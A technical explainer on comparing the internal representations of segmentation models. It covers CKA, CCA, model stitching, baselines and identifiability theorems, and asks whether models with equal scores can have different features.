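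### Pixels, images and layers

Most research on these measures uses image classifiers, which often have a single feature vector per image near the output. A segmentation model has a grid of vectors at every layer, so researchers have to decide what counts as a sample.

One option is to treat every pixel as a sample. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) does this for convolutional classifiers by stacking all the positions from all the images into one table. With 100 images and a 128×128 grid, the table has about 1.6 million rows. Neighboring pixels have nearly the same features, so the rows are far from independent, and a confidence interval should come from resampling whole images rather than pixels. Nearest-neighbor overlap is also affected, because a pixel's closest matches are often the pixels beside it in any network,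 trained or not. Excluding matches from the same image avoids this.

The alternative is to use one row per image. Flattening a 128×128 grid with 256 channels gives each row about 4.2 million columns, far more than the number of images in any test set. Flattening also ties each feature to a fixed position, so two models match only if they respond to the same thing in the same place. That is appropriate for segmentation but makes the score sensitive to small spatial shifts. Averaging over the grid keeps the number of columns at 256 but erases spatial detail. In the four-pixel example, averaging pixel 1 with pixel 2 and pixel 3 with pixel 4 cancels B's second channel, and CKA rises to 1 for every value of c.

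Averaging can also raise similarity without any shared content. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared language models with image models in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* and found that averaging over the generated words gave a higher CKA than using any single word. Because averaging affects alignment even between unrelated representations, they treated it as a confounder and tested for it by shuffling which text went with which image. Comparisons that average over pixels need the same control.

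Two models may also have grids of different sizes. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) resized one grid to match the other with bilinear interpolation. Enlarging a 7×7 grid to 56×56 turns each position into about 64 nearly identical rows and adds no information. Shrinking the finer grid removes the detail near edges, where segmentation models often differ. Reporting the score at both resolutions would show how much the score depends on that detail.

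In *MOSAIC*, Chanda and Madiraju (2026) compared encoders pretrained on microscope images of tissue at three magnifications. On one collection of slides, the average linear CKA between encoders fell from 0.555 at 5× to 0.498 at 20×, which suggests that the encoders agree less about fine detail. PWCCA on the same data barely changed, from 0.772 to 0.779.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of measure. The decoder's last layer has to support the same labels in both models, so similarity there is weak evidence that the models identify objects in the same way. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other is more informative, but reporting only the best match is misleading. Two models with 20 layers each have 400 pairs of layers, and the highest of 400 noisy scores is likely to overstate how similar that pair is.

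A U-Net's skip connections copy early encoder features straight into the decoder. Two decoders can therefore look similar because both received edges and colors from their encoders, even if the features computed within the decoders have little in common. It helps to score the copied channels separately from the rest.

### Noise, shared labels and outliers

With too few samples, unrelated representations look similar. The linear CKA between two tables of independent random numbers, each with n rows and d columns, is about d/(n + d). For d = 256 channels, this is 0.72 with n = 100 images and falls to 0.02 with n = 10,000 independent samples.

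CCA has the same problem in a more extreme form. For the same kind of random tables, with d channels and n samples, the average squared canonical correlation is d/(n − 1), so 256 channels and 1,025 samples give 0.25. With 256 channels and 257 samples or fewer, the average is 1 whatever the tables contain, because each table has enough columns to reproduce any pattern across the samples. Kornblith and colleagues warned about this failure.

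A debiased version of CKA largely removes the effect by leaving out each sample's similarity to itself, which is large in every model. Klabunde and colleagues cite work that recommends it, especially when there are fewer samples than channels. Debiased CKA assumes that samples are independent, but two adjacent pixels are almost copies of each other, so leaving out self-similarity does not remove the bias if the table includes both. Taking a few widely spaced pixels from each of many images is safer than taking every pixel from a few images.

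The second problem is that directions with large variance dominate CKA, and more samples don't fix this. Suppose two models each have 21 channels, and half the pixels are object and half are background. One channel is the same in both models and equals 3 on object pixels and −3 on background pixels. The other 20 each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the models. These unrelated channels hold 69% of the variance, yet with many samples CKA is 81/(81 + 20), or 0.80. The mean canonical correlation is 1/21, or 0.05, because it counts all 21 directions equally.

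This matters for tied models because two accurate segmentation models both have to separate the classes. If they do so with large activations, CKA will be high even when everything else they encode differs. Subtracting each class's average feature vector before the comparison removes this shared part, and in the example CKA then drops to about 0. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists a similar variant called class-conditional CKA.

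The directions in which a representation varies most are also not always the most useful for the task. Csiszárik and colleagues connected pairs of networks through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Accuracy was lower when they chose those dimensions to preserve the most variance than when they trained them on the task.

One unusual pixel can dominate CKA. For two unrelated models with 64 channels each, compared on 10,000 samples with a typical feature vector length of 8, CKA is about 0.006. If a single pixel has a feature vector about 40 times the typical length in both models, CKA rises to about 0.55. A saturated camera pixel or a black image border could have this effect. To limit it, Wang, Isola and Cheung clipped feature values at the 95th percentile and scaled every vector to the same length before computing CKA. Nearest-neighbor overlap is much less sensitive to such pixels, because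 one unusual sample changes only a few neighbor lists.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The early layers of network A feed a small connecting layer, usually a 1×1 convolution, which feeds the later layers of network B. Both networks stay frozen, and only the connecting layer is trained. If the combined network performs about as well as B, the two representations are compatible at the point where the networks are joined.

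There are two main ways to fit the connecting layer. In direct matching, the layer is trained to reproduce B's activations from A's, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. In task-loss matching, it is trained to make the combined network's final output correct, even if the activations it passes to B are very different from B's own.

In the four-pixel example, stitching works perfectly in both directions. From A to B, the connecting layer passes on A's channel and fills the second channel with zeros. Direct matching gives the same layer, which explains 1/(1 + c²) of B's variance, or 10% at c = 3. This fit shows a difference between the representations that doesn't appear in the mask. From B to A, direct matching explains all of A's variance.

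Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of convolutional classifiers that had the same architecture but different random initializations. With task-loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20 networks came close to the original accuracy at most layers. The worst result came from stitching after the first layer, which still kept 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching did considerably worse and failed at several layers.

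They also showed that stitching can succeed even when CKA is low. They stitched a network to itself with a connecting layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA between the original and transformed activations fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. When separately trained ResNets were stitched together, the transformed activations had an average CKA of 0.92 with the receiving network's own activations. The later layers must have been insensitive to much of what changed, just as B's readout is insensitive to B's second channel.

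### When stitching misleads

A successful stitch is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to classify plain patches of color and another to recognize handwritten digits in grayscale. They stitched the color network into the digit network, then trained and tested the connecting layer on color patches. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tested, although the patches contained no digits. Even random noise worked, as long as it formed ten clusters, one for each class.

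The connecting layer only has to map each cluster of inputs to some activations that B assigns to the right class. Segmentation is more demanding because the layer has to do this at every pixel, but many medical tasks have only two classes. In these tasks, any network whose features separate the two classes, such as polyp and background, may stitch well into any other.

Stitching is guaranteed to succeed at the final layer. Let W_A and W_B be the readout weights of two segmentation models, A and B. If the rows of W_B are linearly independent, which requires B to have at least as many channels as classes, there is always a connecting map M for which W_B·M = W_A, and a suitable offset accounts for the biases. The stitched model then gives exactly A's class scores. If A and B have the same accuracy, the stitched model has it too, whatever their features are.

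Stitching also finds matches between layers that should differ. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected all ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets at many combinations of layers. Accuracy was high whenever the sending layer was deeper than the receiving one, relative to each network's length, even if the layers were far apart. When they repeated the test with untrained networks as a control, accuracy was low almost everywhere, so the connecting layer was not solving the task by itself.

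Balogh and Jelasity found that task-loss matching can even fail to identify a layer as most similar to itself. When they connected layers within a single network, it succeeded only 64% of the time for ResNet-18 and 24% for a small vision transformer, while CKA, PWCCA, Procrustes distance and direct matching succeeded every time. They attribute the failures to the connecting layers producing activations that are unlike those the receiving network normally processes but still lead to the right answer. They recommend direct matching, which doesn't encourage such activations.

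Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a different remedy. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until network A's activations nearly match those for the real image. They train the connecting layer on these synthetic images, with B's own responses to them as the target, and test it on real ones. If B depends on a feature that doesn't affect A's activations, the synthetic images will probably lack it, so B will respond differently to them and the stitch will fail on real images. If A classifies color and B classifies digits, for example, the synthetic images would have the right color but no recognizable digit. In this test, classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks were less similar to ordinary ones than earlier stitching results had suggested.

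Unlike a plain classifier, a U-Net cut at the coarsest layer still needs features from skip connections in B's decoder. If these come from B's encoder, the decoder can get information about the image without using A's activations, and a good score may not be evidence about A. One check is to replace the stitched activations with a constant and measure how far the score falls. A stricter test is to stitch every skip connection as well.

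### Do the measures agree?

A common test of a similarity measure is whether it can match the layers of two networks that differ only in their random seed, since corresponding layers should be the most alike. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers and counted how often each measure identified the corresponding layer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, with eight layers to choose from, and 8.3% of the time for the transformers, with twelve.

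| Measure | ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 96% | 35% |
| Direct matching (fit to activations) | 93% | 25% |
| Stitching with task loss | 35% | 10% |
| Procrustes distance | 19% | 18% |
| PWCCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |

PWCCA did no better than guessing. Procrustes distance may have done poorly because the paper's formula does not rescale activations, so layers with small activations can seem close to everything. All the measures did poorly on the transformers, which is a reason for caution when comparing a SegFormer with a U-Net.

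*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark that tests 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph models. Each of its six tests is based on an expectation about which representations should be more alike. No measure performed best overall. Linear CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for vision models, where nearest-neighbor overlap did best.

The table shows four of the benchmark's tests for ResNet-18 classifiers. The values for shortcuts are areas under a precision-recall curve, and the rest are rank correlations. Higher values are better in all four tests.

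| Measure | Accuracy gap | Difference in outputs | Shortcuts | Layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The shortcut test gives the most encouraging result for comparing models with similar accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial marks to the training images that revealed the correct label to varying degrees, so some networks learned to rely on the marks more than others. All four measures almost perfectly separated the networks by how much they relied on the marks.

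In the first column, which compares ten networks that differed only in their random seed, pairs with closer accuracy had only slightly more similar representations by CKA, and no more similar by nearest-neighbor overlap. Accuracy varies little between seeds, so much of the accuracy gap between any two of these networks is noise, which would weaken any real relationship. Still, the result doesn't support inferring similar representations from similar accuracy.

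The measures can also disagree about which models are alike. In *MOSAIC*, Chanda and Madiraju compared six encoders that summarize whole tissue slides. Linear CKA averaged 0.689 over the pairs of encoders and PWCCA averaged 0.828, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.129. Linear CKA's scores correlated at 0.964 with those from distance correlation, a measure based on the distances between samples.

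Six encoders give only 15 pairs, so the true correlation between PWCCA and CKA could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Even the top of that range is far below 0.964, and PWCCA alone would have ranked the pairs quite differently. CCA is least reliable when there are many dimensions and few samples. The encoders have 512 to 1,280 dimensions and the number of slides was fairly small, so Chanda and Madiraju relied mainly on the other measures.

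### Baselines for a reported value

A CKA of 0.80 between two equally accurate segmentation models is hard to interpret without reference values from the same layers, images and preprocessing. Preprocessing matters because two versions of Procrustes distance in ReSi gave substantially different results when they differed only in how they scaled the activations.

| Baseline | What it helps to estimate |
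|---|---|
| The same model retrained with a new seed | How similar two models are when only chance separates them |
| Untrained copies of both models | Similarity due to the architectures and the images |
| Rows of one table in random order | The score for unrelated samples, including small-sample bias |
| Images shuffled, pixel positions kept | Similarity due to layout, such as sky at the top of street scenes |
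| Class averages subtracted | Similarity beyond what the shared labels require |

The similarity value also needs a confidence interval, computed by resampling images, and a second measure that ignores different transformations from the first. CCA is a useful second measure alongside CKA if there are many more independent samples than channels. Otherwise, nearest-neighbor overlap is better.

Suppose a U-Net and a SegFormer have the same Dice score and a CKA of 0.80 with each other. If two runs of the same architecture with different seeds have a CKA of only 0.82, and an untrained U-Net and SegFormer have a CKA of 0.30, then by this measure the two architectures have learned representations about as similar as those from two runs of one architecture. If the CKA is instead 0.97 between seeds and 0.75 between the untrained models, most of the 0.80 was present before training.

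## Can identical outputs come from different features?

Two equal scores do not establish that two models have equal features, however large the test set. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different internal computations produce the same input-output map, meaning the same mask for every possible image.
2. Many different input-output maps produce the same benchmark score.
3. Two models with the same score can therefore have different features, so inferring equal features from equal scores is invalid.

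In the earlier example of a 1,000-pixel object, counting showed that about 10^377 different masks had the same IoU, Dice and pixel accuracy. It is less obvious that many different computations can produce the same masks, because the models' outputs must match on every pixel of every image.

If two models get different scores on the same images under the same scoring procedure, their masks must differ, and so must at least one of their features, readouts or decision rules.

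Two models can have equal scores but different features. For example, the four-pixel models A and B produce identical masks, and so get equal scores, even though B has a channel that A lacks.

### An old problem in the study of minds

Very different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. In 1967, Hilary Putnam argued that animals with quite different nervous systems might share mental states such as pain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later distinguished weak equivalence, in which two systems compute the same input-output function, from strong equivalence, in which they also use the same algorithm. Two segmentation models that always produce the same mask for a given image are weakly equivalent.

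*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) identifies an invalid inference in research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. If a network works as people do, we can reasonably expect its output to correlate with human data. But some researchers observe the correlation and conclude that the network works as people do, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin compare this to two clocks that have identical faces and both tell the time, though one is clockwork and the other digital. Opening one clock would not show what is inside the other.

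They also point out a double standard. Researchers often treat a match with human data as evidence of a shared mechanism, but when a network fails in ways people don't, they tend to adjust the network rather than give up the claim. Segmentation researchers would be doing the same if they took equal scores from a U-Net and a SegFormer as a sign that the two work alike, then blamed the training data when the scores diverged on new images.

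### Changing a network without changing its output

Some changes to a neural network's weights provably have no effect on its output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists several for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. So does copying a channel and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding a channel whose outgoing weights are zero, whatever its incoming weights.

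Some of these changes are little more than a change of units. If a layer has two uncorrelated channels with equal variance, multiplying one by 10 lowers the CKA between the old and new versions to 0.71, although the mean canonical correlation stays at 1 and every mask stays the same. Adding a channel is a more substantial change, because the new channel could encode which hospital's scanner produced an image without changing the masks.

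### What the readout leaves free

Adding an unused channel may seem like a trick, but the final layer of an ordinary segmentation model already has many directions that don't affect the output. For a pixel with feature vector f, the softmax function converts the readout's class scores, w_c · f + b_c, into probabilities p_c. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores:

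log(p_c / p_1) = (w_c − w_1) · f + (b_c − b_1).

With K classes there are K − 1 of these ratios, and they determine all the probabilities. If f has M channels, the probabilities constrain it along at most K − 1 of M independent directions. Moving f in a direction perpendicular to every w_c − w_1 changes none of the probabilities, and there are at least M − (K − 1) independent directions like this.

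The readout in *U-Net* (2015) takes 64 numbers per pixel. *SegFormer* (2021) uses 256 for its two smallest versions and 768 for the rest.

| Model and task | Channels (M) | Classes (K) | Constrained directions, at most | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, object and background | 64 | 2 | 1 | 63 |
| Small SegFormer, Cityscapes | 256 | 19 | 18 | 238 |
| Small SegFormer, ADE20K | 256 | 150 | 149 | 107 |
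| Larger SegFormer, Cityscapes | 768 | 19 | 18 | 750 |

Two polyp models with 64 channels each could produce identical masks from mostly unrelated features. In each model, the probability of a polyp at a pixel depends on one number, the projection of f onto w_polyp − w_background. The models could agree on this number for every pixel of every image and have nothing in common in the other 63 directions. If all 64 directions had equal variance, the linear CKA and the mean canonical correlation would both be 1/64, or about 0.016.

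A mask constrains the features even less than the probabilities do. With two classes, a pixel's label depends only on whether the log ratio of their probabilities is positive or negative, so models with quite different probabilities can produce the same mask.

A network need not store information in its free directions. If neither polyp model had any activity there, their final features would match, apart from scale.

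Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, deliberately used such directions. The null space of a weight matrix W is the set of vectors z for which Wz = 0, so adding any multiple of z to the layer's input leaves its output unchanged. Cook and colleagues trained small classifiers on features from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with an extra loss term that favored putting more of each feature vector into the null space. Average accuracy was nearly the same as without the extra term. The share of a vector in the null space also helped to identify images from classes absent from training, better than several dedicated methods but not as well as three others.

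The readout calculation covers only the last layer. Features in earlier layers can also differ without changing the output if later layers discard the difference. Max pooling, for example, keeps the largest value in a small window but not its position, so the position can vary without affecting the output unless a skip connection carries it forward.

### When equal outputs do fix the features

If there are enough classes, no free directions remain. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, in that case, two models of this type that always give the same probabilities have the same final features up to an invertible linear map, a property called linear identifiability.

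The proof takes only a few steps. Equal probabilities have equal log ratios, so for any two classes a and b and any input x,

(w'_a − w'_b) · f'(x) = (w_a − w_b) · f(x).

The difference vectors for M pairs of classes form the columns of two M×M matrices, L' and L, which satisfy L'ᵀf'(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f'(x) = A·f(x), where A = (L'ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input. Biases in the readout add only a fixed offset.

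The matrices are invertible only if the M difference vectors are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. K classes have at most K − 1 independent differences, so a model needs at least M + 1 classes. Language models usually have more than enough classes. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000, one for each token, and its feature vectors have around a thousand numbers.

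Typical segmentation models do not meet the condition. A 64-channel U-Net needs at least 65 classes, and a SegFormer needs at least 257 or 769. ADE20K's 150 classes are enough for the U-Net but not for any SegFormer.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows what equal outputs still determine when the condition fails. It studies models that predict the next word, but the same algebra applies to pixels. Two models that output equal probabilities share the part of their features that affects the output, up to an invertible linear map. Features perpendicular to that part can differ freely. The dimension of the shared part, which the paper calls the effective complexity, must be the same in both models, even if they have different numbers of channels. In a segmentation model with K classes it is at most K − 1, so in a polyp model, which has two classes, it is 1.

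This matters for linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a layer's activations to test whether the layer encodes a concept. The one shared direction in a polyp model encodes little more than how likely a pixel is to belong to a polyp. If a probe finds "wet surface" in one model's free directions, a second model that produces identical masks may not encode it at all.

### Nearly equal outputs

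Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so a theorem about exact equality may not apply to them. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly equal probabilities lead to nearly equal features. They measured the difference in probabilities by KL divergence, which for one input is

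KL(p, p') = Σ p_c · log(p_c / p'_c).

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. It is a natural choice because training with the usual cross-entropy loss minimizes the KL divergence between the labels and the model's probabilities.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their features remain far from matching under any linear map, even when both models meet the diversity condition.

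The proof rearranges clusters of features. For example, a street-scene model might have two-dimensional features and five classes, arranged around a circle in the order road, sidewalk, car, tree, sky. Each class has a weight vector that points outward from the center, and the features of its pixels cluster around that vector. In a second model, the order is road, tree, sidewalk, sky, car, and each cluster has moved with its weight vector. Each pixel's features are still closest to the vector for its class, so both models give the same labels. An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or flip the circle, but it can't change which classes are neighbors, so it can't turn one arrangement into the other.

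As the length ρ of the weight vectors increases, the two models' probabilities become more similar, because both models assign almost all the probability to the same class, but their features do not change. The table gives results from a simulated pair of models. Dissimilarity is 0 when the features match and close to 1 when they are unrelated.

| Length of weight vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Largest dissimilarity | Mean canonical correlation |
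|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.9996 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.9998 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.9998 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.0010 |

KL divergence falls this far because it gives very little weight to unlikely classes. Suppose one model gives a pixel a probability of 0.999 for road, 0.000999 for sidewalk and 0.000001 for sky, and another model swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.007, but the ratio of sidewalk to sky probability is 999 in the first model and 1/999 in the second, and the identifiability proof relies on these ratios.

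The rearrangement requires more classes than channels. With 19 classes and 256 channels, the weight vectors are normally linearly independent, so a linear map could put the clusters in any order. Even without rearranged clusters, segmentation models of that size can have different features at a KL divergence of exactly zero, because the features can differ along the free directions.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) found a similar rearrangement in trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose final feature vectors had only two numbers. In one training run, the cluster for trucks was between automobiles and ships, and in another it was between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their features was only 0.55.

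These two models performed about equally well, but their outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.13, higher than any value in the table. The pair shows that trained models with similar performance can have different features, but not that trained models with nearly identical output probabilities can.

A different measure of distance between outputs does limit how much the features can differ. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) compare the logarithms of the probabilities, so that unlikely classes also count. For each class, they rescale the log-probabilities by how much the class's log ratio to a reference class varies across inputs, then take the standard deviation of the difference between the two models. They make a similar comparison across classes for each input, and the distance is essentially the largest of these values.

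If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity, measured after applying each model's class weights, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of channels. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two channels and about 0.008 for 64. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to be informative. The proof also requires more classes than channels, so it doesn't cover most segmentation models.

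### Students that match their teacher

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. The logit distance d is the root-mean-square difference between two models' class scores, once each model's scores have been centered to average zero across classes. For models with M channels and enough classes, they proved that

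mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (M·μ),

where μ is the variance of the class scores in the weakest of their M main directions. If the scores hardly vary in one direction, the models have to be very close for the bound to guarantee anything.

If no class probability falls below some minimum τ, the squared logit distance is also at most 4·log(τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. This bound is usually too loose to be useful. For example, if τ is 0.0001, the factor is about 3.4 million.

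They tested the difference with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The teacher classified synthetic images of birds into 33 classes and had also learned 33 attributes, such as the color of the crest. Each of its feature vectors had ten numbers. Some students learned by minimizing KL divergence, others by minimizing the difference in logits. They then measured how well a linear classifier could recover the attributes from each student's features.

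| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The students' class accuracies are within a point of each other, but the KL students lost almost all of the attribute information. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.03. This is stronger evidence than the simulated pair, because all of these networks learned their features through training. However, the setup made losing the attribute information more likely. The students had no attribute labels, and KL divergence barely penalized them for failing to match the small differences between unlikely classes that reflected the attributes.

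The teacher has 33 classes and ten channels, so its logits determine its features up to a linear map. That would not be true of a polyp model with 64 channels, where a student could match the teacher's logits perfectly and still learn only one direction of the teacher's features.

### Why robustness narrows the choice

If accuracy doesn't determine a network's features, other pressures might. To find out which ones do, Braun and colleagues analyzed a network simple enough to solve exactly, with two layers and no activation function:

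y = W₂W₁x.

The hidden representation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes h to Qh but leaves the output unchanged. All the weights that minimize training error form the solution manifold. The weights can move along it continuously, changing the hidden representation without changing the network's output on the training data.

A network can solve the same task with very different hidden representations. In one demonstration, the network had to learn where items belonged in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

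An even smaller network, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, shows which pressures reduce this freedom. If the correct answer is y = 4x, its two weights must satisfy w₁w₂ = 4. The weights (2, 2) and (100, 0.04) give the same answer for every x, so they score the same on any test set. Adding noise to the input doesn't separate them either, because both networks multiply the noise by 4.

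Noise in the weights affects solutions with the same product w₁w₂ differently. If independent noise with a small variance s² is added to each weight, the product has a variance of about (w₁² + w₂²)s², which is 8s² for (2, 2) but about 10,000s² for (100, 0.04). The solutions most robust to this noise are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), whose hidden activations differ only in sign.

Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected training error is lowest for solutions that minimize

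‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs. All solutions of this kind for the same training data have the same hidden representation, up to a rotation or reflection, so the linear CKA between any two of them is 1.

Robustness to input noise favors a smaller overall map W₂W₁ but barely constrains the hidden representation. Low test error doesn't determine that representation either, because a network can do better on new data by changing how it responds to input directions absent from the training set. Such changes don't constrain how it represents the training inputs.

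For networks with ReLU activations, the evidence is experimental. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, taken together, resembled a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image, but the probabilities and the predictions for new images could change.

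They also rewrote networks with exact changes, such as rescaling or adding units, that preserve the output for every possible input. These changes alone gave the hidden layer a pattern of similarities that the task did not determine. The rewritten networks had the same test error as the originals without noise, but with noise in the weights, networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units got worse faster. An added unit leaves the output unchanged only while its outgoing weights are exactly zero, and noise in those weights lets its activity affect the output.

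Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, may be one reason separately trained networks end up with similar features.

### Does similar representation imply similar function?

Braun and colleagues also showed that networks with identical hidden representations can compute different functions, because their next layers can differ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, although the reverse is not true.

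The two results are compatible because "functional" has a different meaning in each. For Braun and colleagues, a network's function is its actual input-output map. For Almudévar and Ortega, two representations are functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about it, whatever the networks' existing readouts do with that information. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the representations and Y is the task, the condition is

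I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

where I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about Y once Z₁ is known. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input X in place of Y. When the correct output depends only on the input, two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the task.

Suppose two models have identical features, but one model's readout marks polyps and the other's marks surgical instruments. Their input-output maps differ, but their features are functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, because for each task, a new readout could perform equally well with either model's features.

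Counting only usable information, meaning information that a chosen family of predictors can extract, makes the idea measurable. Two representations may differ if the family contains only linear maps but be equivalent if it includes more flexible networks.

The study tested these ideas on 58 trained image classifiers, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. A pair of layers counted as functionally similar if the stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiving network's own accuracy. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance that a pair met this threshold approached 100%. But many pairs with low representational similarity also met it. The study only stitched networks of the same broad type and did not include transformers, so it did not test pairs like a U-Net and a SegFormer.

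Almudévar and Ortega also proved that functional similarity on a detailed task carries over to any coarser version of it. For example, two models with the same information about 19 street classes must also have the same information about road versus everything else, but models that match on road may still differ on the other 18 classes. Agreement on a two-class medical task is therefore weaker evidence of similar features than agreement on the 150 classes of ADE20K. Agreement on ADE20K also constrains up to 149 directions of the final features, instead of one.

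### From possible to likely

These proofs show that models with identical outputs and different features exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Researchers constructed most of the pairs by permuting clusters, adding units or arranging activations in the shape of elephants. The trained examples are image classifiers with unusually small feature vectors of two or ten numbers, which have less room for information that the output hardly reflects.

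Other results suggest that training may restrict features more than the proofs require. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) allows a small error instead of requiring exact equality, and reports that existing pretrained models come close to identifiability in this sense. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers have found linear similarity between models trained with cross-entropy, even though KL divergence does little to guarantee it. They suggest that early training may be partly responsible.

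The identifiability theorems also cover only the final features. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe extending them to intermediate layers as an open problem. In a segmentation model, those layers include the whole encoder and most of the decoder.

A tie in accuracy can be useful evidence that two models have similar features, even though it doesn't prove it. Suppose that half of all pairs of models have similar features and that 90% of those pairs tie. If 60% of the pairs with different features also tie, a tie raises the probability of similar features only from 50% to 60%. If just 10% of them tie, the probability rises to 90%. Estimating how often models with different features tie requires measuring trained networks.

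## What differs inside segmentation models that score alike?

To estimate how often models with equivalent scores have different features, researchers could train many networks, use an equivalence test to find the pairs that tie, and compare those pairs layer by layer. Recent studies have each done part of this. *Rethinking Diffusion Segmentation* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) formally tested for ties but did not compare representations. Four other studies compared features inside segmentation models but did not test whether the models' scores were equivalent.

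### Removing the transformer

Many medical segmentation networks combine convolutional layers with transformer blocks. Wald, Roy and colleagues (*Primus*, 2025) tested whether nine widely used networks of this kind need their transformer blocks. They replaced the blocks with identity maps, which pass their input on unchanged, and compared Dice scores on abdominal CT scans. One network, UTNet, uses attention to merge two streams of features, so they used a simple convolution and upsampling step there instead.

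Six of the nine networks lost less than 3% of their performance. Four of those six sometimes did better without the transformer.

Wald and colleagues trained the original and altered versions of each network separately, with three seeds each. The result therefore shows that a network can learn the task without its transformer blocks, but not that the original network did not use them. The original might rely heavily on attention to find the kidneys, and the convolutional layers might learn to find them only when the network is trained without attention.

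Disabling the blocks in a trained network would be a more direct test of what that network relies on. But the later layers would then receive activations unlike any from training, so a large drop in Dice could come from this mismatch as well as from the loss of information.

Wald and colleagues also used CKA to compare features layer by layer. For each architecture, they compared the three original networks with each other as a baseline, then with the three altered ones. The table shows these results alongside the effect on Dice.

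| Network | Parameters in transformer blocks | Performance without them | Final-layer features without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuse | 54% | Sometimes better | Little changed |
| TransUNet | 80% | Sometimes better | Little changed |
| TransBTS | 67% | Sometimes better | Little changed |
| CoTr | 22% | Sometimes better | Changed |
| UTNet | 26% | Less than 3% lower | Little changed |
| SwinUNETR | 8% | Less than 3% lower | Little changed |
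| UNETR | 92% | Clearly lower | Little changed |
| nnFormer | 63% | Clearly lower | Changed |
| SwinUNet | 91% | Clearly lower | Changed |

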